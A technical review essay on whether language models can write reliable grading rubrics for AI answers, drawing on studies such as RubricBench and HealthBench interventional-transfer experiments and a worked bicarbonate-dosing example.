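# Can a model write grading criteria for knowledge it does not have?

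## What grading criteria contain and who must know what

A rubric is a list of requirements that a grader checks one by one against an AI language model's answer, to evaluate or train the model. Each requirement is a criterion, which the answer either meets or fails. Many rubrics also give each criterion a weight, so that a wrong drug dose lowers the score more than a clumsy sentence does.

Rubrics came into use because many requests to a language model have no answer that a program could match. A program can compare a sum with the correct number or run code against tests, but it can't check a treatment plan or a contract memo in these ways. Such answers can instead get one overall verdict, such as a score from 1 to 10 or a choice between two answers. However, models that learn to grade from choices between two answers tend to overrate superficial features like length and formatting, as Gunjal,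 Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards*. A score alone also doesn't explain why an answer earned it. With criteria, a developer can read why an answer lost points and change what training rewards, which Shan and Shao (2026) list as an advantage in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*.

Experts can write rubrics, but their time is expensive. Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, a test of medical conversation, and few projects can pay for that. Language models now write most rubrics, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). So one model's criteria often determine what another model's answer must contain to count as good medicine, law or science. If the first model lacks the relevant knowledge, its criteria might still identify good answers, or they might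 reward only the outward signs of expertise.

### Writer, judge and policy

Grading by rubric involves three roles. The writer writes the criteria. The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The policy is the model in training, whose answers the judge grades. Shan and Shao also separate these roles in their notation, calling them the rubric generator, criterion evaluator and policy.

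People can fill the first two roles, but often models fill all three. In the medical experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, the policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that produced 16 answers to every question. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the criteria, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. One model can also fill two roles. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write rubrics and then apply them.

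The judge's marks become a reward, the number that training pushes the policy to raise. Gunjal and colleagues compute it like this:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here k is the number of criteria, w is the weight of a criterion, and c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between a question with seven criteria and one with twenty. In another version, which did somewhat better in training, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10.

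### One question and its seven criteria

The appendix of the same paper includes a medical question and its rubric. A 50-year-old man weighs 65 kg and has dangerously acidic blood, with a pH of 7.05 and a base deficit of 40 mEq/L. (The base deficit is the amount of acid-neutralizing base the blood lacks, in milliequivalents per liter.) How much sodium bicarbonate, a base, should he get in the first four hours?

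GPT-4o did not have to work this out when it wrote the criteria. It also had a reference answer, meaning an answer that the experimenters trusted. The reference answer multiplies the base deficit by the body weight and by 0.3:

40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq

That is the amount for a full correction. A rapid full correction is risky, so the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq over the first four hours.

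The rubric has seven criteria. Two are labeled "essential": the answer must apply the formula with its factor of 0.3, and it must recommend about 150 mEq over the first four hours. Three are "important": the answer should explain why the first correction is only partial, show the multiplication that leads to 780 before giving the reduced dose, and include the patient's weight and blood values in the explanation. One "optional" criterion gives credit for reading the base deficit as a sign of severe acidosis that calls for caution. The last criterion, a "pitfall", covers the mistake of giving the full amount without mentioning the risks of overcorrection.

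For training with the formula above, Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfall criteria. They phrase pitfalls positively, so an answer earns the points by avoiding the mistake. The total weight is 2 × 1.0 + 3 × 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 5.3.

Suppose the policy gets everything right by this rubric except the dose, and recommends half of the full amount, 390 mEq. It meets six criteria and fails an essential one, so its reward is (5.3 − 1.0) / 5.3, or about 0.81. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses equal weights, which would give a reward of 6/7, or about 0.86.

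Published sources disagree on whether 390 mEq is a mistake. The pharmacy reference site GlobalRPH recommends this dose, half of the total deficit, over three to four hours. Pfizer's *Prescribing Information* gives 2 to 5 mEq per kilogram over four to eight hours, which is 130 to 325 mEq for this patient, and advises against attempting full correction within the first day. So 150 mEq is a defensible dose near the low end of one published range, but it can't be calculated from the total deficit of 780 mEq. A specialist who had never seen the reference answer could easily have written 200 or 300 into the criterion. Sources also differ on the factor of 0.3 used to calculate the deficit. *Sodium Bicarbonate Dosage*, a page on Drugs.com, gives 0.2 for adults, which would make the full amount 520 mEq. For newborns, *ABCs of base therapy in neonatology* reports the 0.3 formula and a common habit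 of giving half the result, but favors a smaller dose of 1 to 2 mEq per kilogram.

This makes it fairly easy to see where each criterion came from. Only a writer with the reference answer could be expected to arrive at "about 150 mEq", and much the same is true of 0.3 and 780. Anyone with clinical training could have used the question alone to write the criteria on partial correction, overcorrection and the severity of the acidosis. The criterion that the answer use the patient's weight and blood values requires no medical knowledge, since those values are in the question.

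The reference answer may not come from an expert, either. Gunjal and colleagues say that experts or stronger language models wrote their reference answers. One of their sources is a dataset from *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* (2024). Chen, Cai and colleagues built it by taking medical exam questions with known answers and having GPT-4o write full responses that reached those answers. The exam key confirms only the final answer in such a response, and the rest comes from the model. It is unclear whether the bicarbonate question has this origin.

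### Four kinds of criterion

For this question, it matters where the knowledge is when the judge applies a criterion. This report uses its own division of criteria into four kinds on that basis. The table shows a requirement about the patient's dose worded in four ways.

| Kind | Wording | Who must know the right dose |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-stating | "Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours" | The writer |
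| Deferring | "Recommends a medically accurate dose" | The judge |
| Form | "States a dose for the first four hours" | Neither |
| Checking | "The total dose equals the answer's own dose per kilogram times 65" | Neither |

A fact-stating criterion contains the knowledge itself. Guides for rubric writers often require this kind. Under the guidelines for *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that mix several mental skills, writers should replace "Calculates the length of side AB" with "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters". A judge who knows no geometry can then grade the answer by reading it. Gunjal and colleagues similarly told their writer that a non-expert reader should not have to infer anything or look anything up. Such criteria let a weak judge grade beyond its own knowledge, but the judge will also enforce the writer's errors, and will confidently mark down the patient's 390 mEq.

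A deferring criterion relies on the judge's knowledge, so anyone can write one for any question without reading it. In one comparison condition, Gunjal and colleagues used the same four criteria for every prompt, one of which requires correct information free of factual errors. This is a reasonable standard, but the judge has to supply any knowledge about bicarbonate needed to apply it.

Form criteria concern length, structure, tone, terminology or the mere presence of a topic. The criterion about the patient's weight and blood values is close to this kind, since an answer could meet it and still recommend all 780 mEq at once. *Rubricon* (2026), a system that generates and prunes rubrics, includes a prompt for finding criteria that a weak, evasive answer could pass while a strong one might fail. One example is a criterion that gives credit for stating a formula, whether or not the result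 is correct. The "neither" in the table needs a qualification. "Mentions the risk of overcorrection" is a form criterion because the judge only has to find the topic in the answer, but somebody had to know that overcorrection was worth mentioning.

A checking criterion sets a test that the judge can run without knowing the answer. None of the seven bicarbonate criteria is purely of this kind, though the one about the multiplication would be if it required only that the total match the figures shown in the answer. The writer must still know which test is worth running, and the judge must be able to run it. A wrong answer can also pass if it is internally consistent.

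*CriticGen* (2026) divides criteria differently, into subjective quality, objective correctness, and "self-derived constraints" such as the absence of contradictions between steps. The last group overlaps with checking criteria. But "objective correctness" covers both "about 150 mEq" and "a medically accurate dose", and only the first requires the writer to know the amount.

### Three questions about the writer

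Whether a model can write criteria for knowledge it lacks is really three questions, and the answers may differ.

A rubric writer has to name the requirements that matter, because the policy loses no points for violating a requirement the rubric omits. Yang and colleagues give a toy example in which an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but then places it in Asia. The model-written rubric checks only the capital, so the answer gets full marks. Nearly any language model can place Paris in Europe, so the omission is an oversight rather than a gap in knowledge.

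A writer may also think of the right requirement and then fail to select it. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the source documents for four legal due-diligence tasks and had it propose grading criteria. The full pool of proposals covered 87.6% of the requirements in rubrics written by senior professionals. An automatic ranking then chose 60 proposals without access to those rubrics, and coverage fell to 34.9%, although a different set of 60 would have covered the full 87.6%. The drop probably overstates how badly a model would judge which requirements are important, because the ranking did not use a model's judgment of importance. It favored proposals that resembled many others in the pool.

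To write a fact-stating criterion, the writer must know the correct fact. A writer who knows that the dose matters but not what it should be can only write one of the other kinds. Leaving the fact out can let wrong answers pass. In a second example from Yang and colleagues, a criterion asks for a definition of convergence without saying what convergence means, and an answer with a wrong definition passes.

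Criteria can sometimes rank answers better than their writer could produce them. Shen and colleagues rank answers by their weighted sums on a rubric, so only the order counts. A writer who could not have come up with 150 mEq might still write the criterion "gives much less than the full deficit in the first four hours". This puts an answer of 150 above an answer of 780, which may be the comparison that matters most for the patient, but it does little to separate 150 from 200.

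Ranking answers may be easier than producing them. *Inside-Out* (2025) documents cases in which a model fails to generate a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet scores that answer above every incorrect candidate. The model did this without written criteria. The result makes a yes to the third question plausible, but someone still has to show that the advantage remains when the model puts what it knows into written criteria.

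### What "not knowing" can mean

The *Inside-Out* cases also show that a model can fail to produce a fact it has in some sense learned. So "the writer does not know" can mean at least three things: the model never learned the fact, it learned the fact but does not recall it when asked, or it can recall the fact but does not apply it.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated the first two using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as learned if the model could supply it in its original passage, and as known if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it, in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had learned 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33% without intermediate reasoning. Across the models in the study, reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that the models had learned but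 could not recall directly. The models found it harder to answer questions that reversed the usual direction of a fact, but they recognized the correct answers to these questions just as well in a multiple-choice test.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, found a similar pattern in 16 older open models. When given only the first token of the correct answer, often just a few letters, the models corrected between a fifth and a half of their errors on longer answers. The first token is itself a hint, so not every correction proves that the model already had the fact.

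The difference between recall and recognition matters for rubrics because a model has to recall the dose to write "about 150 mEq", while a judge with a deferring criterion only has to recognize a good dose in the answer. The same model could therefore fail to write the criterion but still judge the answer correctly. Wikipedia is a favorable case, though, because developers train their models on it heavily, whereas a hospital's local dosing custom may never have been in the training data.

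Maloo (2026) examines knowledge that models have but do not apply in *KWBench*, a set of 223 professional tasks that never state what kind of problem they pose. In one task, a company gets a takeover offer with a 48-hour deadline and an exclusivity clause. An experienced adviser would take the hurry as a sign that the buyer thinks the company is worth more than the price. The models tend to calculate a valuation instead, although they can explain this kind of signaling correctly when asked. The best of 16 models, Claude Opus 4.6, passed the core requirements on 27.9% of the tasks, and answers that failed them still met about half of the remaining criteria. Maloo tested models on answering, not on writing rubrics, but a rubric writer with the same weakness would write careful criteria for the valuation, perhaps with every figure right, and none about the deadline.

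## How model-written criteria differ from expert-written ones

Comparing a model's rubric with criteria people wrote for the same request can show what the model left out. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides human-written criteria for 1,147 requests from existing test sets. Each request comes with two answers and a record of which one people preferred. A judge earns a point for picking the preferred answer, so guessing would score about 50%.

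Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose hard pairs, keeping only those that met at least one of three conditions. The first is that the worse answer looks better because it is at least one and a half times as long, has neater formatting or sounds more confident. The second is that the request has several requirements, including unstated ones. For example, an explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents should avoid jargon, even if the request doesn't forbid it. The third is that faulty reasoning can be easy to miss because the conclusion is correct.

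Nine annotators wrote the human criteria. Some were practitioners who knew the domains, and others were PhD candidates in computer science or related fields. For each request, two people independently wrote criteria without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer merged their lists, keeping only criteria that had consensus. Most rubrics have four to six yes-or-no criteria. These annotators are experts in evaluating model answers rather than in medicine or law, so the benchmark can't show much about knowledge as specialized as a bicarbonate dose.

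Each judge then picked answers without criteria, with criteria it had written itself, and with the human criteria. The table gives the percentage of correct picks.

| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria | Gain from own to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
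| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |

Two of the judges did worse than guessing when they had no criteria, which is possible because so many of the pairs are misleading. All seven did better with criteria they wrote themselves, but most improved by only a few points. The human criteria added another 22 to 28 points. Newer, stronger models may write better rubrics, but GPT-5.1 gained just as much from the human criteria as GPT-4o-mini, a far less capable model.

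The main problem seems to be the criteria rather than the judges. On 100 random pairs, human judges picked the preferred answer 92% of the time with human-written criteria and 61% of the time with criteria written by Gemini. When Gemini was the judge, its accuracy fell from 83% to 54%. Zhang and colleagues don't report how well people did without criteria, so Gemini's criteria may have misled them or just been little help.

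More computation didn't help either. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics per request and 46.8% with 32. Repeatedly revising its rubric lowered its accuracy from 46.7% to 45.7%, and Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy stayed within about a point whichever method it used. By contrast, two criteria picked at random from each human-written rubric brought Gemini-3-Flash to 75.4%.

### What the models' rubrics leave out

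Zhang and colleagues also compared human-written criteria with those from five published methods of getting a model to write rubrics. Recall, the share of human criteria that have a counterpart in the model's rubric, ranged from 26% to 54%. CheckEval had the highest recall, but it starts from broad criteria compiled by people, so the model did not find all of the matching criteria unaided.

Two criteria count as the same only if they would accept and reject essentially the same answers. Under this strict rule, "gives no more than 200 mEq in the first four hours" would not match "recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours", although both would fail the dangerous answer of 780 mEq. A language model did the matching, and people who checked 200 model-written criteria agreed with it 79% of the time.

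Conversely, between 54% and 76% of the model-written criteria matched no human criterion. Zhang and colleagues call this the "hallucination rate", which overstates the problem. Three of the five methods produce 13 to 15 criteria per request, and a rubric of 15 that included each of the annotators' five criteria once would still have a hallucination rate of two thirds. In a separate analysis, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion was, from 1 to 5. Human criteria averaged 3.8 and model-written ones 3.7. Most of the model-written criteria were reasonable, although 18% received the lowest rating, for irrelevant or invented requirements, compared with 10% of the human ones.

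The OpenRubric method recovers nearly half of the human criteria, which for a typical rubric is two or three. Yet Gemini-3-Flash scores only 58% with it, against 75% with only two human criteria. This may be because models recover mostly the obvious requirements, which both answers meet, and miss the few that separate a good answer from a bad one. It is less likely that OpenRubric's dozen extra criteria distract from the useful ones, because RocketEval, which writes only four or five criteria per request, does no better, at 57%.

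Two of the published examples fit this explanation. In one, a user asks for generic Java code that converts queries in SQL, the standard language of relational databases, into queries for MongoDB, a database that works differently. The code should "handle all the cases". That isn't realistic, and the human rubric starts from there:

- The answer must acknowledge that covering all cases is impossible or unrealistic.
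- It must define which queries it supports and which it excludes.
- It must implement the conversion for the supported queries.

The model-written rubric treats "all cases" as a requirement. It also requires specific tools, such as the JSqlParser library, and the Visitor pattern for organizing the code, though the user asked for neither. The first of the two answers presents a partial converter as if it handled everything. The second explains that full conversion isn't feasible and offers code for a limited set of queries. The human-written rubric favors the second answer, which is honest, while the model-written rubric rejects it as incomplete and accepts the first answer's false claim.

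The writer did not check whether the job could be done, and ignorance of databases is an unlikely explanation. It came up with both JSqlParser, a real library for reading SQL in Java, and the Visitor pattern, a common way to process a query once it has been read. That takes a good deal of knowledge about the job.

The other request is, in full, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". It gives no interest rate, and it isn't clear whether the 120,000 is a single deposit or a yearly one. A single deposit would grow to about 291,000 at 3% a year, or about 689,000 at 6%. Yearly deposits at 3% would come to about 5.7 million. The human criteria require an answer to point out the missing information, avoid calculating from guessed figures, and ask the user. Under the model's rubric, an answer only needs correct arithmetic given its own assumptions, so one that assumes 3% passes and one that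 asks for the rate fails.

The human rubric is also open to dispute here. An answer that calculates the result at 3%, says clearly that the rate is only an example, and asks for the real one would break the rule against guessed figures. Many users would probably find that answer more helpful than the question alone. But the model's rubric doesn't distinguish stated assumptions from hidden ones, and the missing knowledge is again trivial, because any model that can calculate compound interest has the information that the result depends on the rate.

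### Missing knowledge or wrong priorities

If models wrote worse criteria mainly because they lacked knowledge, the accuracy gap between model-written and human-written criteria should be widest in technical subjects. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy by domain for two judges using OpenRubric. Each cell below shows accuracy with the model's own criteria, accuracy with human-written criteria, and the difference, in that order.

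| Domain | Share of pairs | Gemini-3-Flash | DeepSeek-v3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 7.0% | 25.3 → 91.3 (+66.0) | 31.3 → 95.0 (+63.7) |
| Coding | 23.9% | 59.0 → 88.2 (+29.2) | 58.7 → 92.6 (+33.9) |
| General chat | 36.5% | 54.4 → 82.1 (+27.7) | 61.3 → 79.7 (+18.4) |
| Science and mathematics (STEM) | 23.8% | 65.2 → 84.4 (+19.2) | 55.6 → 89.2 (+33.6) |
| Instruction following | 8.8% | 74.2 → 85.5 (+11.3) | 62.9 → 71.0 (+8.1) |

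The gap is by far the widest for safety, though this result is based on only about 80 pairs. In the published example, a user wants a detailed description of a real pop star's headless body, including the neck stump and feet. The human-written criteria require a brief, respectful refusal, while the model-written criteria call for vivid sensory detail and favor the answer that supplies it. Developers train their models to refuse many requests of this kind, so the model that wrote the criteria could probably have recognized the problem.

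The instructions to the writer may have contributed. The OpenRubric prompt calls for a checklist to judge whether an answer "strictly and accurately follows all directives" in the request. It also mentions implicit constraints, but its examples are answering every sub-question and maintaining context. Taken literally, these instructions give the writer little reason to add a criterion that rewards refusing or admitting that the task is impossible. This prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the other four methods scored between 29% and 39% on safety with the same two models. It would be easy to test a prompt that has the writer first consider whether the request can and should be fulfilled, but Zhang and colleagues report no similar experiment.

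Missing knowledge looks most plausible in STEM, where DeepSeek-v3.2 gained about 34 points from the human criteria and Gemini-3-Flash gained only 19. DeepSeek applied the human criteria better than Gemini did, so its problem was writing its own. Its own criteria did not help it in STEM, where it scored 56.0% with no criteria and 55.6% with the ones it wrote. It may have lacked the scientific knowledge, or it may have had the knowledge but chosen the wrong criteria. Having DeepSeek judge with Gemini's criteria would help show how much of the difference comes from which model wrote them. Identifying missing knowledge would also require knowing how many of the human STEM criteria state facts, but the analysis does not classify them that way.

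By a rough calculation that weights each domain by its share of the pairs, STEM contributes about 4.6 points of Gemini's 27-point gap and about 8 points of DeepSeek's. Even if missing knowledge caused the entire STEM gap, that would explain about a sixth of Gemini's total gap and somewhat more than a quarter of DeepSeek's. Missing knowledge could also cause some of the coding and chat gap, so its share could be higher. But most of the gap lies outside STEM, where the published examples involve things that models can easily explain when asked.

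Zhang and colleagues conclude that the cause is "cognitive misalignment", meaning that models don't share people's sense of which requirements matter. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* adopts the same explanation. It fits this benchmark well, and it is consistent with how models handled the takeover offer in *KWBench*, where they had the knowledge but didn't apply it. Extending it to every field would be a mistake, because this benchmark's requests seldom need specialist training. In medicine, *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that models catch the general intent of a question but miss clinically grounded criteria.

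### Different criteria, similar grades

A rubric can differ from an expert's and still produce similar grades. There are signs of this in RubricBench, where RocketEval, Auto-Rubric and OpenRubric recover 35% to 48% of the human criteria, but all reach 57% to 58% accuracy with Gemini-3-Flash as the judge.

Hong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?*, found a similar split in rubrics for a more technical task, grading AI agents that try to reproduce the experiments in a research paper. These rubrics take experts a great deal of work to write because every paper needs its own. The researchers tried four ways of generating them with two models. They measured how similar the criteria were in meaning to the expert ones, and how closely the resulting scores agreed with the scores from the expert rubrics.

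Giving the model additional support in writing criteria substantially improved the agreement of scores, and the best setup came close to the human baseline. The similarity between model-written and expert-written criteria improved much less, so the models produced roughly the same grades with different criteria. This is encouraging for anyone who only wants to rank agents, but less so for someone who wants to know exactly what an agent got wrong.

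The model-written rubrics also consistently split the work into overly small steps, leaned toward high scores, and adapted too little to the paper's field. The first two faults may be connected, since a long list of small steps gives credit for every easy one. The third is the most relevant to missing knowledge. A specialist knows which detail of an experiment in that field decides whether the result will hold up, but a generic list of implementation steps could easily give that detail no more weight than the rest.

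### How much two good rubrics should overlap

It is hard to judge whether recall of 26% to 54% is low without knowing how far two competent writers would agree. Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) offer one of the few measurements in *DRACO*, where they train AI agents to carry out long tasks in simulated apps, such as following every artist of a certain genre in a user's playlists. GPT-5.4 writes criteria from the instruction, then adds more after reading each attempt. They took its criteria for two different attempts at the same task and had another model pair up the ones that meant the same thing. GPT-5.4 recovered only 43% of its own criteria from one attempt to the other.

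The 43% figure comes from only 24 pairs, and some of the disagreement is legitimate. Seeing an agent follow artists from somebody else's playlist suggests a criterion that a different mistake would not. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much GPT-5.4 varies under identical conditions. It does show that a perfect match is the wrong target, even when the writer has the same knowledge both times.

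Qwen3.6-27B, the smaller model that Gandhi and colleagues were training, recovered 21% of GPT-5.4's criteria when both wrote for the same attempts. That is half of GPT-5.4's overlap with itself, so GPT-5.4's own variation doesn't fully explain the gap. The two models differed much less in applying criteria. Given the same ones, they reached the same verdict 89% of the time.

Qwen also had trouble merging the proposed criteria into a final list. It kept 80% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 kept, but its lists averaged 15.3 criteria, compared with 6.3 for GPT-5.4. Many of the extra criteria were useless for training because every attempt passed them. As in the legal due-diligence experiment, the problem was selection.

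Zhang and colleagues could have provided the same kind of baseline for people. Two annotators independently drafted each rubric before the reviewer merged the drafts, so the overlap between the drafts would show what a second human writer achieves. The paper reports agreement only for the matching of criteria, not for the drafts. Without that overlap, we can't tell whether a recall of 54% is poor or close to what another person would manage. GPT-5.4's 43% isn't a substitute, because the tasks and matching rules are different. The large difference in accuracy is much better evidence than recall that the models' rubrics are worse.

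### When the model knows more than the human writer

In some cases the human rubric writer, rather than the model, may lack the necessary knowledge. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built *WebDevJudge*, a test for judges of web pages, and began by writing rubrics by hand. They estimate that each rubric took 20 minutes, not counting research. The writer needed to know how similar applications usually look and behave, and some requests, such as scientific simulations, also required specialized knowledge of the subject. The annotators had backgrounds in computer science and software engineering, which don't make them experts in every subject a simulation might cover.

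Li and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the rubrics. For requests that referred to real applications, its criteria were often good and sometimes more detailed than the human ones. For vaguer requests, some criteria were too specific or too broad. More detail doesn't necessarily reflect more knowledge, since a rubric for a copy of WhatsApp can be long without being insightful. But a model's training data describes many applications, so its rubric may plausibly include features that a busy annotator forgets, and these would count as hallucinations when compared with the human list.

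Agreement on grades was also nearly as high with Gemini's criteria as with human-written ones. Without criteria, two annotators agreed on which page was better, or that the two were tied, 65% of the time. With human-written criteria, they agreed on 92% of 50 cases. A third annotator who used Gemini's criteria instead reached 90% agreement. This doesn't show that the grades were correct, since people who follow the same checklist can agree on the same mistake. In RubricBench, by contrast, human judges lost 31 points when they switched to Gemini's criteria.

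The choice of requests may explain much of the difference. Before any rubric was written, Li and colleagues removed requests that were unsafe, unclear or not feasible to build. The RubricBench examples (the headless pop star, the savings question and the SQL converter) have those three problems. Li and colleagues also told their annotators to try out the working pages, to put function before looks, and to use the rubric to decide only when a choice was difficult. So Gemini's criteria did well where the request made sense as stated and people could make up for a bad criterion. This supports the idea that models are better at listing a task's requirements than at noticing problems with the task itself.

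### What experts fail to write down

Experts may also know more than they put into their criteria. *JudgmentBench* (2026) tests this with 30 realistic tasks from commercial law, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favor. Claude Opus 4.6 did each task at three levels of quality, set by a system prompt that asked for excellent, good or intermediate work on six dimensions, including analytical depth, precision and nuance.

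Practicing lawyers with a median of ten years' experience then assessed the results. On some tasks they scored each version with a rubric written by legal experts and reviewed by other legal experts. On other tasks they chose the better of two versions at a time. The researchers compared the order each method produced with the intended order using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and random orders average 0. The lawyers' comparisons reached 0.908, and their rubric scores reached 0.150. Comparisons were also faster, with a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for rubric scoring. GPT-5.4 also recovered the intended order better through comparisons.

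Qualified people wrote and applied these rubrics, but the rubrics barely recovered the order. One explanation in the paper is that people find it easier to compare two things than to score one. Another is that experienced lawyers recognize persuasive force or strategic judgment when they see it but struggle to list it in advance. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

The rubrics and the quality levels may also measure different things. The same model wrote all three versions from the same documents. If the "intermediate" version still contains the right clauses and deadlines, a rubric about clauses and deadlines should score it about as highly as the "excellent" one. The intended order is also open to question, since GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent version to the good one in only 69 of 100 comparisons. So the result doesn't prove that expert rubrics are nearly worthless.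 In RubricBench, several judges using human criteria picked the preferred answer about 85% of the time. But many of those pairs had one answer with a definite flaw, which is easier to put into a criterion than a difference in depth or nuance.

A model that copied an expert's rubric perfectly would also copy its omissions. If the expert wrote no criterion about strategic judgment and the model wrote a good one, the model would lose points for it on any measure of overlap between the two rubrics.

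A low match is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks knowledge. It shows that the two rubrics differ, but the cause could be a missing fact, a wrong priority, a strict matching rule or a second reasonable opinion. A better test would be to ask the model directly about each human criterion it missed, for example whether any program could convert every SQL query for MongoDB. If the model answers correctly, it had the knowledge and left it out. A low match also doesn't show how much the missing criteria matter to the quality of an answer, which researchers have tested more directly by editing answers to HealthBench conversations.

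## Whether meeting the model's criteria also meets the expert's

For a model-written rubric to guide improvements, an answer that gets better by its criteria should also get better by an expert's. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) tested this by editing answers to HealthBench questions so that they did better or worse on one rubric, then checking whether their scores on the other rubric moved too.

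### How interventional transfer works

The method uses an expert rubric and a model-written rubric for the same question. A judge marks which criteria in each rubric the original answer meets. An editing model then rewrites the answer to meet every criterion in one rubric, changing as little else as possible, and the judge marks the new version against the other rubric. A separate edit of the original answer makes it fail every criterion.

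Both results are counted in the rubric the editor was not given:

gain after a "pass" edit = (criteria newly met − criteria newly failed) / criteria unmet at the start

loss after a "fail" edit = (criteria newly failed − criteria newly met) / criteria met at the start

When there are many questions, Skalnes and colleagues add up the criteria across all of them before dividing. If the two rubrics were identical and the editor made no mistakes, the gain and the loss would both be 100%.

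As a toy example, suppose someone answers the bicarbonate question by calculating the full deficit of 780 mEq and recommending 390 mEq over the first four hours. Suppose also that a model without the reference answer has written five criteria and an expert has written four.

| Writer | Criterion | Original | After "pass" edit | After "fail" edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | States a dose for the first four hours | met | met | unmet |
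| Model | Warns about overcorrection | met | met | unmet |
| Model | Calls the acidosis severe | met | met | unmet |
| Model | Advises repeat blood tests | unmet | met | unmet |
| Model | Explains what a base deficit is | unmet | met | unmet |
| Expert | Calculates the full deficit as 780 mEq | met | met | met |
| Expert | Gives less than the full deficit in the first four hours | met | met | unmet |
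| Expert | Explains the risk of overcorrection | met | met | unmet |
| Expert | Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | unmet | unmet | unmet |

Both edits here target the model's rubric. The "pass" edit reasonably adds a line about blood tests and a definition, but it leaves the dose at 390 mEq. The answer still misses the one expert criterion it had missed before, so the gain is 0/1, or 0%. The "fail" edit deletes the dose and the warning, so the answer no longer meets two of the three expert criteria it had met, a loss of 67%. The gain can be negative, for example if the longer answer no longer had room for the calculation.

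### Results on HealthBench

Skalnes and colleagues used 105 HealthBench conversations, 15 from each of seven themes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra both wrote and edited the answers. Three models wrote rubrics from the conversation alone: Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Anthropic's Opus-5. They were told to write criteria specific to the case, not generic ones like "medically accurate", so the rubrics couldn't leave the judge to decide what was accurate. The judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, marked each criterion three times, and the majority verdict counted.

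| Edit | Counted in the other rubric | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the model's criteria | Expert criteria gained | 11% for Opus-5, not clearly above zero for the other two |
| Pass the expert criteria | Model's criteria gained | Clearly above zero only for Qwen3.8-27B |
| Fail the model's criteria | Expert criteria lost | 55 to 70% |
| Fail the expert criteria | Model's criteria lost | 40 to 65% |

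Lowering an answer's score on one rubric also lowered its score on the other by a lot, but raising it had little effect on the other. Going by the reported differences between writers, the gain was about 5% for DeepSeek and about zero for Qwen. Only Opus-5's lead over Qwen is statistically clear, with an interval of 4 to 17 points.

These percentages have different denominators, so the result is more lopsided than it looks. GPT-5's answers in the same study met about two thirds of the expert criteria. If an answer started at that level, gaining 11% of the unmet criteria would raise its share to about 71%, while losing 55 to 70% of the met criteria would lower it to between 20 and 30%. The counts also aren't weighted by the points that physicians gave each criterion, so the 11% could include a vital warning or only minor courtesies.

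Skalnes and colleagues then repeated the experiment one criterion at a time, editing the original answer separately for each. They call a criterion irrelevant if the edit doesn't change the result on any criterion in the other rubric. Of the model-written criteria that the original answer failed, 82 to 87% were irrelevant to the expert rubric, compared with 47 to 57% of those it met.

### Shared basics, different improvements

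As with RubricBench, the model and the experts seem to agree on the basics. A strong answer already covers these, and deleting them lowers its score on both rubrics. The model and the experts seem to disagree about what would make a good answer better, so meeting the model's remaining criteria does little to raise the score on the physicians' rubric.

*GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found something similar without editing. Eight models each answered 700 questions in healthcare, finance, law and online research. Rankings of the answers from GPT-5.2's rubrics had an average correlation of 0.43 with rankings from expert rubrics. Among the three answers that the expert rubrics rated highest, the correlation fell to 0.17. Some of that drop would happen with any two imperfect rubrics, because answers of nearly equal quality are hard to rank.

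One reason to be careful with this reading is that the "fail" edits were much more drastic than the "pass" edits. The editor had instructions to keep the length about the same, but answers edited to fail the model's rubric shrank to 42% of their original length on average, and those edited to fail the expert rubric shrank to 62%. Deleting more than half of a medical answer will remove things a physician wanted, whichever rubric guided the deletion.

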